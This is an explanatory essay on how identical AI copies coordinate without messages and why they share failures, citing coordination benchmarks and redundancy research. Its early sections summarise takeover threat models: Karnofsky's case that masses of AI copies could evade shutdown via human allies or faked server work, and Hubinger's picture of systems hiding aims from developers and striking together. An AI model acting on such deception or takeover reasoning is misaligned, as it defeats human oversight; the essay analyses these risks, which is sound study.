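# Why identical AI copies that coordinate well can also fail together

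## Identical copies and the case for and against their advantage

Developers usually train an AI model once and then run many copies of it. One customer may have thousands of copies answering calls, driving vehicles or watching cameras at the same time. Because the copies share a design, each can work out what the others are likely to do, and a group of them may be able to act together even when its members cannot exchange messages. The copies also share the design's flaws, so an input that makes one copy act wrongly will tend to do the same to the rest. A person who finds such an input may be able to use it against the whole group.

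Writers on AI risk have mostly treated easy coordination as an advantage AI systems would have over people. But identical copies also share defects, and how much these reduce the advantage depends on what inputs the copies receive, what an adversary can find out, and how many copies have to keep working.

### Policies, copies and observations

A policy is the rule that determines what an agent does based on what it observes. In a modern AI system, the policy is a trained model, which consists of a very large set of numbers (the weights) and the program that applies them. An observation is any input to the model, such as a camera image, a radio report, a page of text, or the record of what has happened to that instance since it started. A copy is one running instance of a policy.

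If π is the policy and oᵢ is what copy i observes, then copy i takes the action aᵢ = π(oᵢ). Identical copies share the same π but may have different oᵢ. For example, if one copy of a driving model has an empty road in front of it and another has a stopped bus, they will act differently while following the same policy. A copy that has dealt with false alarms all morning has those alarms in its input, so it may treat the next alarm differently from a copy started a minute ago. These differences in what copies observe, due to their locations or histories, are called divergent observations.

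Copies are "identical" here only if they have the same weights. Companies often train a general model further on their own data, which is called fine-tuning and changes the weights. Two models that different companies have fine-tuned from the same original are therefore similar, but they have different policies. Written instructions are part of the input, so two copies with the same weights and different instructions are still identical, though their observations differ.

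Many models also choose partly at random, so two copies can answer the same question differently. In that case, π gives a probability for each action, and the copies share these probabilities but each draws its own action separately. The simplest case is a deterministic policy, which always produces the same action from the same input.

### Friction

In *On War*, published posthumously in 1832, the Prussian general Carl von Clausewitz used the word "friction" for everything that makes real war harder than war on paper. Orders arrive late, officers misread them, or messengers get lost and never deliver them. Rain slows the guns. Each problem may be minor, but together they cause a plan that looked easy on the map to fail. Clausewitz attributed much of this to the fact that even a battalion consists of individuals, any one of whom can cause delays.

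Armies reduce friction with drill, common doctrine, and telling junior officers the purpose of an order so that they can act sensibly when orders stop arriving. Much of this effort goes into making officers predictable to one another. Identical copies have that predictability from the start. A copy that has lost contact with the others can predict what they will do by working out what it would do in their position. Since they run the same policy, the prediction should be right as long as its guess about their position is right. Shared-design coordination is acting together in this way, relying on the shared policy instead of messages. Researchers have begun to measure how well current models do this. Copies should also misread orders less often, since the reader interprets language by the same rule as the writer.

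Some friction would remain. A common design reduces a copy's uncertainty about how the others would respond to a given situation, but not its uncertainty about which situation they are in. It does not repair a broken bridge, clear fog from a lens, or show a copy places beyond the reach of its sensors.

### The argument from numbers

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, argued in 2022 that AI systems could defeat all of humanity combined if they had that aim. He used "defeat" to mean killing, enslaving or forcibly containing everyone. He wanted to establish what would happen if AI systems had such an aim before asking whether they ever would.

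Karnofsky thought that AIs of roughly human ability would be enough to pose the danger, because there could be so many of them. Other accounts, such as the philosopher Nick Bostrom's, had relied on machines far more intelligent than people. Karnofsky drew on a forecasting report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra and supposed that a model able to do anything a person can do remotely from a computer would arrive around 2036. Training a model takes far more computing power than running it, so on those assumptions, whoever trained the model could use the same computing power to run several hundred million copies for about a year each. That would be more than 100 times the active and reserve strength of the US armed forces, and roughly 5–10% of the world's working-age population. The copies could then earn money, rent more hardware and look for ways to run more copies on the hardware they already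 had.

Karnofsky expected that a large population of AI systems would find some way around attempts to switch off their servers. They might recruit human allies to rent property and machines for them, or make a company's servers appear to be still doing the company's work. He was also not convinced that AI systems controlled by many rival companies and governments would keep each other in check. He argued that if the systems are willing to side with each other against people, the important comparison is between the total number and resources of AIs and those of humans.

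All of this depends on Karnofsky's premise that people consistently build AI systems that coordinate with each other to overthrow humanity. Several hundred million human recruits would need officers, supply, a chain of command and a great deal of time to become a force, and friction at every level would make them much less effective. For AI copies to do much better, something about them must make coordination easy.

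### Hubinger's argument from similarity

In 2020, Evan Hubinger, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, claimed that the first systems with general intelligence are likely to be very similar to each other, according to the institute's newsletter.

Hubinger's reasons were mostly economic. Because training is much more expensive than running, the owner of the first advanced system will deploy many copies of it, fine-tune them for new jobs, and seldom train a new one from scratch. Most other organisations will find it cheaper to buy or license that system than to build a rival. The few that build one, perhaps a government that cannot rely on another state's AI, will copy the method that has already worked, because a failed training run costs too much. Developers will also use the first system to help build its successors, so the successors will tend to share its properties.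 By the time smaller and more adventurous groups can afford to try something different, Hubinger expected their systems to be too far behind to matter much.

If that is right, AI systems should find it easy to coordinate, since they will have similar structures and may even share nearly all of their weights. Hubinger also concluded that such systems would be less likely to give people a warning. A deployed system that hides its real aims from its developers may have to act early if no other system shares those aims, before a rival acts or it is replaced. An early attempt may fail in public and put people on their guard. Systems that share their aims don't have this reason to hurry. They can all wait for the best moment and then act at once, and Hubinger thought people would be unlikely to recover from such an attempt.

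Readers of the argument found historical examples to support both sides. Fighter aircraft of the same period tend to resemble each other even when enemies build them. The Messerschmitt 109, the Spitfire and the Zero, for example, were all metal-skinned monoplanes with powerful propeller engines. But the Manhattan Project developed two quite different atomic bombs in parallel because its leaders were not sure which design would work, and both did. An organisation has a reason to develop a second design when it cannot risk the failure of its only one.

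There is also some technical evidence about whether models from separate training runs come out alike. Statisticians divide the average squared error of a prediction into three parts:

expected error = bias² + variance + noise

Bias is the distance between the truth and the average prediction of many separately trained models. Variance measures how widely the individual models' predictions scatter around that average, and noise is the error that no model could remove. In 2020 Yang and colleagues and, separately, Adlam and Pennington found that as neural networks grow, variance rises to a peak and then declines. Very large networks should therefore differ less from one training run to the next. This only partly supports Hubinger, because similar predictions on a test set do not establish similar aims, and nobody has said how small the variance would have to be. Small variance also means that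 nearly all the error that better training could still remove is bias, which the models share.

### Shah's reply

The most thorough reply came in the comments on Hubinger's post, from Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher. Shah objected to treating similarity as a single quantity. He expected AI systems to be alike in their algorithms and unlike in the data used for fine-tuning, and he thought that a system's aims depend a good deal on the fine-tuning. People should always say in what respect systems are alike, he suggested. (He did expect systems to be similar in how well their aims match human ones, but because people would work to make it so.)

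Hubinger answered that fine-tuning matters less as models become more general. He argued that a model that can already do every task only needs to be shown which one to do, and he did not expect this to change the model's ultimate goals. The two did not settle the question, but their disagreement is about fine-tuned variants of a model, not copies with exactly the same weights. Hubinger's claim about coordination is most plausible for these identical copies.

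Shah objected to that case as well. He noted that humans are built very much alike and still fail to coordinate or strike bargains. Even identical systems could come into conflict if they have indexical preferences, which refer to whoever holds them. For example, two people who both think "I want the money" are rivals because each wants it for themselves. Similarly, two copies of a guard whose policy is to protect "my site" will both want the only reserve unit, and each can predict that the other wants it too. Hubinger accepted that AI systems would probably have some indexical preferences, at least where they serve users who have them. But he expected the systems to be much more alike than people are, and to cooperate fairly well regardless.

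Shah seems to be right about the logic, but how much it matters depends on the builder. A shared policy guarantees that copies can predict each other, but they may still have different purposes. A designer who wants the copies to act as one force can remove this source of conflict, without making their policies any less alike, by writing the goal to refer to the whole force instead of the individual copy. Another commenter noted that agents of similar design may find it easier to verify things about each other, which helps them trust promises but also carries a risk, because it helps them believe threats.

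Shah also thought there would probably be warnings, because a group of AI systems might try to deceive people, do it badly and get caught. Hubinger replied that a coordinated attempt is harder to bungle. That is a fair answer if the danger is that one system slips while the others perform well, but it is less convincing if the mistake is in the policy they share. Copies with the same policy would judge when to act in the same way, so if that judgement is wrong, they may all act too soon.

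### The shared failure region

The same thought leads to a more general counterargument, which goes in three steps:

1. Coordination without messages needs sameness. A copy can predict the others only so far as they decide as it does.
2. Sameness means a shared failure region. The failure region of a policy is the set of inputs on which it acts wrongly, and copies with the same policy have the same one.
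3. One trick may therefore work on every copy.

Strictly identical copies share a failure region by definition. If F is the set of observations o for which π(o) is the wrong action, then F depends on π and not on which copy is acting. It is less certain how much sameness coordination needs. Drivers, for example, avoid collisions by all keeping to the same side of the road, and they can disagree about almost everything else.

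The conclusion includes the word "may" partly because an adversary can't use every input in the failure region. Low sun at a certain angle might blind a camera, but an adversary can't control the sun's position. A trigger is an input in the failure region that an adversary can produce on purpose, such as a painted sign or a forged message. The adversary has to find a trigger, which then has to reach each copy in a form that still falls inside the region. Divergent observations can prevent this. A sign that deceives one copy at noon may not deceive another at dusk, or one that has just dealt with a similar sign. So although the copies always share the same weakness, they may not all be exposed to it at the same time.

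### Ten copies at ten sites

A small example shows both effects. Ten copies of one policy guard ten sites, one copy at each. An attacker has jammed their radios, so they cannot communicate. Each copy observes its own site and knows that the other nine guards have the same policy. A copy works if it acts correctly on what it observes. The defence holds while at least five copies work, so the attacker has to make six fail.

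Suppose each guard can either hold the outer fence or fall back to the inner one, and a gap opens if neighbouring guards choose differently. Ten human strangers without working radios would have to guess what their neighbours will do. An AI copy can consider what its neighbour is probably seeing and how their shared policy would respond to it. If the attack looks much the same from both sites, the two copies will make the same choice and leave no gap, even without communicating.

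Now suppose the policy wrongly opens the gate to any van in a certain delivery firm's colours. If the ten guards had unrelated designs, an attacker who discovered this flaw in one would learn little about the other nine, and might need as many as six different tricks. But the same trick will work on ten identical copies, provided the van looks much the same to each camera. How likely six copies are to fail together depends on how closely their errors are linked. Even if the trick works at every gate, the attacker still has to get a van to six of them.

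## How copies act together without exchanging messages

Two neighbouring guards from the example above have to choose the same fence while their radios are jammed. The northern guard can estimate what the southern guard observes, using a map, its own view of the attack and the last report it received. It can then work out what it would do if it observed that, and choose the action that fits that answer.

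Copy 1 forms an estimate ô₂ of copy 2's observation o₂ and predicts that copy 2 will take the action π(ô₂), where π is the policy they share. If the policy is deterministic and ô₂ = o₂, the prediction is certain to be right. If the estimate is wrong, the prediction can be wrong too. For example, the northern guard may face fifty attackers and assume that the southern guard does too, when the southern guard faces none. The northern guard will then correctly work out how the policy responds to fifty attackers but wrongly predict what the southern guard will do.

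Suppose two copies of an AI guard a northern and a southern site, and each tries to predict what the other will do. If both follow the same deterministic policy and observe the same thing, they will make the same choice. This does no harm when they need to act alike, but if exactly one of them should leave to help a third site, either both will go or both will stay.

When a language model has to predict what its copy will do, it works from an input that describes its own situation rather than literally running its policy on the copy's input. The copy then acts on a different input, so shared weights do not guarantee that the prediction will match the action. Researchers therefore have to measure whether models coordinate well in this way.

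### Focal points

In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling described how people can also coordinate without messages. They look for a focal point, which is an option that stands out to everyone involved for reasons other than how much they would gain from it. For example, two friends who lose each other in Paris might both go to the Eiffel Tower, although any other landmark would work just as well if both went there.

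*Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the idea with a game in which two players each choose a number from 1 to 100 and win a prize if the numbers match. Two players who choose at random will match 1% of the time. People do much better because many of them choose 1, 50 or 100.

A player trying to match another player's choice may name the first option that comes to mind, name the one they expect to come first to the other player's mind, or look for a rule that singles out one option. For example, few people think of 1 first when asked for a number, but two players can both arrive at it because it is the smallest positive whole number.

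Identical copies should have more focal points than people do. An option that stands out to one copy will stand out to another with the same input, even if nobody else would notice it. An arbitrary habit of the model can be as good a focal point as the Eiffel Tower if every copy has it.

### How often copies agree

The most direct comparison between copies and people comes from Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*. They measured the agreement rate, the probability that two agents choosing independently give the same answer. If the first agent gives answer a with probability p(a) and the second gives it with probability q(a), then

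agreement rate = Σₐ p(a) × q(a)

where the sum runs over all possible answers. For example, if two copies each answer "blue" with probability 0.8 and "red" with probability 0.2, they agree with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68.

Two identical deterministic copies with the same input have an agreement rate of 1, so they get the highest possible score in a game that rewards matching and the lowest possible score in a game that rewards differing. An agent that chooses uniformly at random among n options matches another agent 1/n of the time and differs from it (n−1)/n of the time, however the other agent chooses. If the options are the twelve months, it differs about 92% of the time.

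Ballestero and colleagues tested 16 language models and 301 people in the United States on 12 open questions, such as naming a city, a colour, a car manufacturer or a month. In one condition, participants only had to pick a valid answer. In another, they had to match the answer of an unseen partner, and in the third, they had to differ from it. Each person took part in one condition, received $1 and could win another $1. The researchers put every question to every model 50 times in each condition, in separate conversations, which produced 28,800 answers. They calculated how often two answers drawn at random would be the same.

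| Pair | Just pick | Match | Differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 14% | 31% | 4% |
| Two copies of one model | 58% | 72% | 27% |
| Two different models | 36% | 52% | 8% |

In the last column, a lower figure is better. Copies were more than twice as good as people at matching, but they gave the same answer more than a quarter of the time when they were trying to give different answers.

Most of the copies' lead over people in matching was there before they tried to match. Their agreement rose by 14 percentage points when they tried, while people's rose by 17 points from a much lower start. But the copies did change their answers on purpose. The number 1 made up about 6% of the models' answers when they just had to pick a positive number and 79% when they had to match. When they had to match on a car manufacturer, 98% of their answers were Toyota, while the most common choice among people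 was Ford, with 47%.

Models trying to differ from their partners often gave the same answer. When they had to name a month that their partner would not name, September made up 30% of the answers. A model may avoid January because it is an obvious choice and pick a less obvious month. If its copy does the same, both can end up picking the same month.

Individual models varied widely around these averages. Google's Gemma 3 27B agreed with itself 92% or 93% of the time whether it was told to just pick, to match or to differ. Gemini 2.5 Pro, also from Google, agreed with itself 85% of the time when trying to match and 12% when trying to differ. Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet agreed with itself less often when trying to match (79%) than when just picking (89%). All 16 models were better than people at matching and worse at differing. The researchers collected these answers in November 2025, and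 developers have since released much stronger models.

### Different models and more randomness

As the table shows, pairing different models lowered agreement from 27% to 8% when the aim was to differ, and from 72% to 52% when the aim was to match. The mixed pairs still matched more often than people did, probably because developers train their models on much of the same text.

Ballestero and colleagues also varied the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's output is. At a low temperature a model nearly always produces the most probable next word, and raising the temperature makes less probable words more common. Setting the temperature as high as each model allowed made copies agree less in all three conditions, so they became better at differing and worse at matching. The lowest setting had the opposite effect. Even at the extremes, copies remained better than people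 at matching and worse at differing.

The models could have differed more than they did. When the researchers asked each model to list 100 valid answers (or all of them, for months and letters) and then choose one at random, two copies agreed 12% of the time. When only one copy used this procedure and the other tried to differ without it, they agreed 4% of the time, as rarely as people did. Much of that improvement came from the two copies following different procedures.

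The copies usually understood the task, but copies that know they should differ may still choose the same way of doing so. Another model sorted their written reasoning by strategy. Reasoning about obscure answers was 68 percentage points more common in the differing condition than in the picking condition, but agreement was only 31 points lower. Telling a model that its partner was an identical copy raised agreement by only 1.7 points when the aim was to match and lowered it by only 2.0 points when the aim was to differ.

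Failing to spread out can lead to worse results even when nobody is trying to exploit it. Ballestero and colleagues describe two firms that use AI to screen the same applicants, half of whom are highly productive. Each firm can hire a quarter of the applicants, and its AI can concentrate on either CVs or reference letters, which are equally informative. If one firm's AI reads the CVs and the other's reads the letters, 73% of the people each firm hires will be highly productive. If both read the same documents, the figure falls to 69% because they make the same errors.

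### The symmetry trap

Naming a month is a single choice, but copies that work together usually have to make many choices in a row, splitting up for some and meeting for others. *Theory of Scene* (Yuan, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tests both with a benchmark called DivvyBench. Two copies of a model have ten steps to take eight targets, such as coloured balls on a table or rooms to search in a house. They choose at the same time and cannot exchange messages.

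In one version, a copy takes a target by selecting it alone, and if both copies select it in the same step, they collide and get nothing. In another version, both copies must select a target in the same step to take it. A third version mixes the two kinds of target. The copies succeed only if they take all eight targets before the steps run out.

Simple arithmetic explains why dividing the targets is harder than meeting. If two copies choose independently from the same probabilities over K targets, they will select the same one at least 1/K of the time. With eight targets, they therefore differ with probability at most 7/8. To finish in the minimum of four steps, they have to differ with eight targets left, then with six, four and two. The best possible chance of doing so is

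7/8 × 5/6 × 3/4 × 1/2 ≈ 0.27

Meeting has no such limit, since both copies can put all their probability on one target.

Yuan and colleagues ran 150 trials of each version with copies of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba. One copy had the label "Leader" and the other "Follower", but nothing said which targets belonged to which. The researchers compared several instructions for how the copies should reason. These are the success rates for four of them:

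| Instruction to both copies | Divide targets | Meet on targets | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the most useful action | 41% | 97% | 57% |
| Predict the other copy and respond | 73% | 87% | 54% |
| Take the option that stands out | 47% | 42% | 50% |
| Work out one division of labour and take your part | 99% | 100% | 99% |

Copies that took the most useful action were good at meeting but poor at splitting up. Asking them to predict each other helped them split up but made them somewhat worse at meeting. Yuan and colleagues call this the symmetry trap: copies that act at the same time without messages collide when they should split up, and the usual ways of separating them also separate them when they should meet. Karuturi, Bukkapatnam and colleagues use the same name in *The Symmetry Trap* for a related problem in training, where learners that start out identical settle on a poor outcome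 in games that reward them for acting differently.

Prediction fails when copies must divide targets between them, because a copy that predicts its twin mostly repeats its own reasoning. Suppose each expects the other to take the red ball and therefore reaches for the blue one. Both predictions are wrong, and the copies collide on blue. In the trials, copies predicted each other's choice correctly about 90% of the time when they had to meet, which they could already do without predicting, but only about 30% of the time when they had to divide the targets. Seeing the other copy's earlier moves did not improve predictions in the dividing task.

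The instruction that worked was for each copy to decide from the scene whether the team should meet or split up, and then to find a way of dividing the targets that any copy could find. For instance, the copies might list the targets alphabetically. If they have to meet, both take the first target on the list. If they have to split up, the leader and the follower take different parts of the list.

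Dividing targets without exchanging messages depends on having something to tell the copies apart. When Yuan and colleagues gave both copies the same description and set the temperature to zero, the copies divided the targets successfully in only 0.7% of trials, even with the best instruction. Calling them "A0" and "A1" raised this to 93%, and "Leader" and "Follower" raised it to 100%. Raising the temperature helped much less than adding labels, bringing copies with identical descriptions to only between 11% and 13%.

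A label is part of a copy's input, so copies with different labels observe slightly different things. With two copies, the difference is one bit. Real copies will often have a label, such as a serial number or the name of the site they are guarding. The ten guards could agree in advance that the northernmost goes first when only one should leave its post. Copies could also settle such questions using a shared seed, a secret random number given to all of them beforehand, so that outsiders cannot predict the result.

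How well copies coordinate also varies from one model to another. Given the same simple instruction to take the most useful action, copies of OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-20B succeeded in 93% of the dividing trials and 83% of the meeting trials. Copies of Google's Gemma 4 26B succeeded in 49% of the dividing trials and 100% of the meeting trials. Nobody had designed these models to favour splitting up or meeting in this game, so a developer would have to test a model to learn which its copies tend to do.

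### Larger groups

Copies also have to avoid all doing the same thing when they share a resource. Yuan and colleagues used an existing test in which five copies privately harvest from a common pool, such as a fishery. The pool regrows after each round but collapses if it falls too low. When the copies were told to take the most useful action, the pool lasted on average only about a quarter of the 12 rounds. Asking them to predict each other extended this only to about a third, because copies that expected the others to take a lot had a reason to take a lot first. Copies that worked out a fair division kept the pool going for 85% of the rounds.

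Larger groups find it harder to meet when every copy has to be there. If each copy independently selects the right target with probability p, then N copies all select it with probability pᴺ. At p = 0.95, two copies succeed about 90% of the time and five only 77%. When only a few copies need to meet, a larger group makes it easier. *More than Independent* (Tan, Olhava and colleagues, 2026) studied groups of up to 128 copies and found that larger groups settled on a common meeting place more often. Groups that mixed two models did so less often.

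### Why another study found better coordination

Aharon and colleagues tested more than 20 models and found that they often coordinated as well as people or better, which may seem to conflict with the trap. The researchers used 28 multiple-choice questions that earlier researchers had asked people in Amsterdam and Nottingham. When asked to coordinate, the models did about as well as people on the Amsterdam questions but clearly worse on the Nottingham ones. Models from the same family agreed more than models from different families.

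Much of the difference comes from the tasks. The Amsterdam and Nottingham questions reward only matching, and copies in DivvyBench also matched very well, succeeding 97% of the time under the simplest instruction. Dividing the targets is a separate ability that the multiple-choice questions do not measure, so the two studies' results on what models can do conflict less than their headline findings suggest.

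Coordinating through focal points also requires an option that stands out. When Yuan and colleagues gave their copies the focal-point prompt that Aharon and colleagues had used, success at meeting fell to 42%. Eight similar targets may stand out in several different ways, and the copies may not settle on the same one. In the Nottingham questions, people often relied on cultural associations, while the models tended to choose the most central option. Asking the models for the option most culturally relevant to people raised their agreement to or above the human level.

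More reasoning did not help. Aharon and colleagues found that OpenAI's GPT-oss-120B often produced long explanations and then chose the first option on the list. They had shuffled the lists, so the first option varied. Copies that take the first option reliably make the same choice only when their lists are in the same order.

Aharon and colleagues did find one kind of division that a model handled well. In the Bargaining Table, two players on a board each say who should get every disk. If they agree on a disk, the chosen player receives its value, and if they disagree, both incur a penalty. When the researchers paired GPT-oss-120B with the recorded choices of human players, it did about as well as a program that gave each disk to the nearest player. Both players can see their different positions on the board, and these positions distinguish them as the labels "Leader" and "Follower" did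 in DivvyBench.

### When copies see different things

So far the copies have mostly had the same view of the situation. Yuan and colleagues tested what happens when they don't by showing the two copies the same targets in different orders. The rules told the copies that the orders might differ.

When told to take the most useful action, the copies succeeded at meeting 97% of the time if both saw the targets listed in the same order. Success fell to 0.7% when one copy saw the list shuffled and to zero when it saw the list reversed. Each copy chose the first target it saw, which worked only because both saw the same one first. For the same reason, reversing one copy's list raised success at dividing the targets from 41% to 95%. With the same policy, a trivial difference in what the copies observed could nearly eliminate their coordination or greatly improve it.

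Copies that looked for a common division did much better, meeting in 93% of trials with the reversed list. They often sorted the targets by name, which gave both copies the same order whatever they had seen. Sorting is a practical way to handle differing observations, but it works only for facts that both copies have, so the northern guard still wouldn't know about attackers that only the southern guard can see.

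Copies may also have different roles. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) uses a game in which one player, Alice, sees either a cat or a dog, and the other, Bob, has to guess which it is. Alice can signal by turning a light on or off without losing points, or she can give up 5 points to remove a wall so that Bob sees the animal. A correct guess earns them 10 points and a wrong one loses them 10. Either player can also back out for a small reward.

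The light works perfectly if both players give "on" the same meaning, whether cat or dog. Nothing in the game favours either meaning, so partners who have agreed nothing in advance should remove the wall and accept a guaranteed 5 points. Google's Gemini 3 Pro always used "on" for cat, so it coordinated well with itself. Other models were less consistent, and pairs of different models often did worse than if they had removed the wall.

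Coordination got worse when Hayler and colleagues then told the models that their partner was an identical copy. This should have helped, since a model could ask what it would guess in Bob's place and signal accordingly. As Alice, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had been removing the wall about 75% of the time. Once it knew Bob was a copy, it did so only about 5% of the time. Otherwise it turned the light on regardless of which animal it saw, so Bob could learn nothing from the signal.

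Alice and Bob face different questions. Alice has to choose a signal for a dog, and Bob has to decide what the light means. A shared policy ensures that two copies in Alice's role would choose the same signal, but not that Bob will read the signal as Alice meant it. Ballestero and colleagues gave both copies the same question, and telling the models about their copies helped slightly. In the cat and dog game, that information seems to have made the models confident in a shared understanding they did not have.

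Telling the models to avoid arbitrary conventions fixed the problem in this game, because they then removed the wall. But the same advice can make copies too cautious. When Yuan and colleagues tried it in DivvyBench, the copies managed to meet only 67% of the time. Copies need some arbitrary rule to choose among equally good targets, and these copies had been told to avoid such rules.

### Working out the rules in advance

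The copies in these experiments had to improvise. Newer models do much better when they can prepare. Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues showed this in *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (November 2026). They gave models including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 the rules of a cooperative game and up to two hours to write a program that would play it with an unknown partner. The models could test and revise a program by having it play with itself. During the actual games, each player acted only on what it could observe and remember.

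One of the games was Overcooked V2, in which two players prepare meals in a shared kitchen. In one kitchen, GPT-6 Astra's programs scored an average of 213 when paired with themselves and 211 when paired with programs that other runs of the model had written independently. Neural networks trained by playing with copies of themselves scored 195 with those copies but only 40 with independently trained partners. In a version of Yokai, a cooperative card game that relies on memory, independently written programs from Claude Fable 5.1 averaged 6.9 points together, compared with 5.7 for pairs of people.

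These results contradict the more pessimistic reading of the cat and dog experiment, at least for strong models with time to prepare. Hayler and colleagues also had models write programs, but gave them only one attempt, and many of the programs failed together. Chirra and colleagues found that testing and revising mattered, and that weaker models still did worse. The programs in their study also fell short of the best specialised methods in Hanabi, a card game in which players cannot see their own cards and must interpret each other's hints.

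This suggests preparing the ten guards for a jammed radio in advance. The model could write and test a rule for when to hold the fence, when to fall back and which guard should leave first, and every copy could then carry the same rule. The rule would be less useful in an attack unlike any the model had tested.

The developer would also have to decide whom the guards need to work with. When Chirra and colleagues asked models for programs that would do well only with copies of themselves, the more capable models wrote programs that scored higher together but lost more when paired with independently written ones. That loss would be acceptable in a force made entirely of identical copies, but it would be a problem if the developer updated only some of the guards.

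## Why copies make the same errors at the same time

The ten guards share every flaw in their policy, including the one that makes them open the gate to a van in a certain delivery firm's colours. But a guard makes that error only when it sees such a van. Copies fail together only when their inputs trigger a flaw at the same time, so the chance of a joint failure depends largely on how often they see the same thing.

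### One input or many

Suppose the policy is deterministic and an input falls in the failure region with probability p, so each copy fails with probability p. Two copies that receive the same input either both fail or both act correctly, so they fail together with probability p. If their inputs are independent, they fail together with probability p². With p = 0.05, they fail together 5% of the time on the same input and 0.25% of the time on independent inputs.

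Real copies are usually somewhere in between. One night a snowstorm may cover all ten sites, and the next night each site may have its own weather. A common shock is one event, like the storm, that reaches many copies at about the same time. Suppose all the copies receive one common input with probability c and independent inputs the rest of the time. Then

probability that two copies both fail = cp + (1 − c)p²

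The error correlation measures how strongly one copy's error goes with another's, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (always together). To calculate it, take the amount by which joint failure exceeds p² and divide it by the largest possible excess, which is p − p²:

r = [cp + (1 − c)p² − p²] / (p − p²) = c

The error correlation therefore equals the fraction of occasions when the copies see the same thing. It does not depend on the size of the failure region, so a more accurate policy will fail less often, but its remaining failures will be just as correlated.

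The attacker in the earlier example has to make at least six of the ten guards fail. With independent inputs, the probability of this happening by accident is

Σ (k = 6 to 10) C(10, k) × 0.05ᵏ × 0.95¹⁰⁻ᵏ ≈ 0.0000028

or about 3 in a million, where C(10, k) is the number of ways to choose k guards out of ten. If c = 0.3, the ten guards see a common input 30% of the time and fail on 5% of those occasions, which gives 0.3 × 0.05 = 1.5%. The other 70% of occasions add almost nothing.

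| Chance of a common input (c) | Two given copies both fail | Six or more of ten fail |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25% | 0.0003% |
| 0.1 | 0.73% | 0.5% |
| 0.3 | 1.7% | 1.5% |
| 1 | 5% | 5% |

Even a small chance of a common input makes joint failure much more likely. Raising c from 0 to 0.1 roughly triples the chance that two given copies fail together and makes the loss of six guards well over a thousand times more likely.

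Each guard fails 5% of the time in every row, so the average number of failures is the same throughout. Common inputs concentrate those failures into fewer occasions. At least one guard fails on 40% of occasions when the inputs are independent, but on only 5% when all the guards share one input. Common inputs would therefore be better for a defence that collapses when any single site is lost. The ten guards can withstand the loss of five sites, so they do better when their failures are spread out.

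### When an adversary chooses the inputs

These calculations assume that inputs arrive by chance. p is an average over the inputs the guards ordinarily receive, but an adversary can choose others. In *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, Eckhardt and Lee (1985) noted that a program is "totally unreliable" if it receives only inputs on which it fails.

Suppose the developer retrains the guards and reduces p from 5% to 1%. With c = 0.3, the chance that six or more fail by accident drops from 1.5% to 0.3%. But if the retrained policy still opens the gate to the painted van, an attacker who knows about the van is no worse off than before. An attacker needs only one working trigger, though a smaller failure region may make one harder to find.

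The attacker can also influence c. Ordinary vans of that kind might turn up at different gates months apart, but the attacker can send them to six gates on the same night. A low error correlation measured in normal use therefore reflects how often the copies happen to see the same thing, which the attacker can change.

### Programs written separately

Eckhardt and Lee studied programs written by different people. Engineers had proposed having several teams write programs to the same specification, then building a system that runs them all and takes a majority vote. If the programs failed independently, a few of them would make the system extremely reliable.

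For each input x, let θ(x) be the proportion of all the programs that programmers might write which fail on x. Two programs chosen at random both fail on x with probability θ(x)². Averaging over all inputs gives

probability that two programs both fail = E[θ²] = p² + Var(θ)

where p is the average of θ and Var(θ) is its variance. Joint failure therefore exceeds what independence predicts by exactly the variance of difficulty across inputs. Programs fail independently only if every input is equally difficult, and Eckhardt and Lee thought this unlikely in most applications.

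They illustrated the result with two coins. Under one condition each coin lands tails with probability 0.4, and under another with probability 0.6. If the two conditions are equally likely, each coin lands tails half the time, but both land tails with probability 0.5 × 0.4² + 0.5 × 0.6² = 0.26, compared with 0.25 for independent coins. Neither coin affects the other, and the extra 0.01 comes from the condition they share.

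Small differences in difficulty between inputs can matter a lot when failures are rare. In one case that Eckhardt and Lee considered realistic, a single program failed on about 2 inputs in 10,000. If programs failed independently, a majority vote among five would reduce the failure rate more than 100,000-fold, to below one in a billion. When they allowed for some inputs being harder than others, five programs reduced it only about a hundredfold, and it took seventeen to get below one in a billion. Adding programs can even make a wrong answer more likely on an input where more than half of the possible programs fail.

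Identical copies are the extreme case. With only one policy, θ(x) is 1 inside the failure region and 0 outside it, so the variance is p − p², its maximum for a given p. Two copies that see the same input therefore fail together with probability p² + (p − p²) = p, as before.

In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 programmers at two universities separately write software for a missile interceptor. The programs failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with AI coding agents, using 23 models and three programming languages. They ran the 48 programs that passed an entry test on a million random inputs. Two or more programs failed on the same input 429 times, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent. They traced many of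 these joint failures to difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification.

Voting still reduced failures. Single programs failed on an average of 387 of the million inputs, while groups of three voting by majority failed on an average of 131. Of the 17,296 possible groups of three, 11,844 never failed. Three deterministic copies of one program would gain nothing from voting, because their answers would always match.

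The same reasoning applies when one copy checks another's work. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) considers a builder that introduces a flaw in situation x with probability b(x) and a checker that misses it with probability t(x). Averaged over situations, a flaw gets through with probability E[b] × E[t] + Cov(b, t). The covariance is positive if the builder tends to introduce flaws in situations where the checker tends to miss them. Ghanem expects this when the builder and checker use the same model, since a model is unlikely to flag code that it treats as normal.

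### The effective number of copies

People often use groups of AI agents to improve an estimate by averaging. If n independent agents each have an error variance of σ², their average has a variance of σ²/n. If each pair has an error correlation of r, the variance is instead

σ² × [1 + (n − 1)r] / n

The effective number of copies is the number of independent agents that would give the same variance:

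effective number = n / [1 + (n − 1)r]

At r = 0.3, ten copies are equivalent to 10/3.7 = 2.7 independent ones. As n grows, this effective number approaches 1/r, so at r = 0.3 it can never exceed 3.3, and at r = 1 it is always one.

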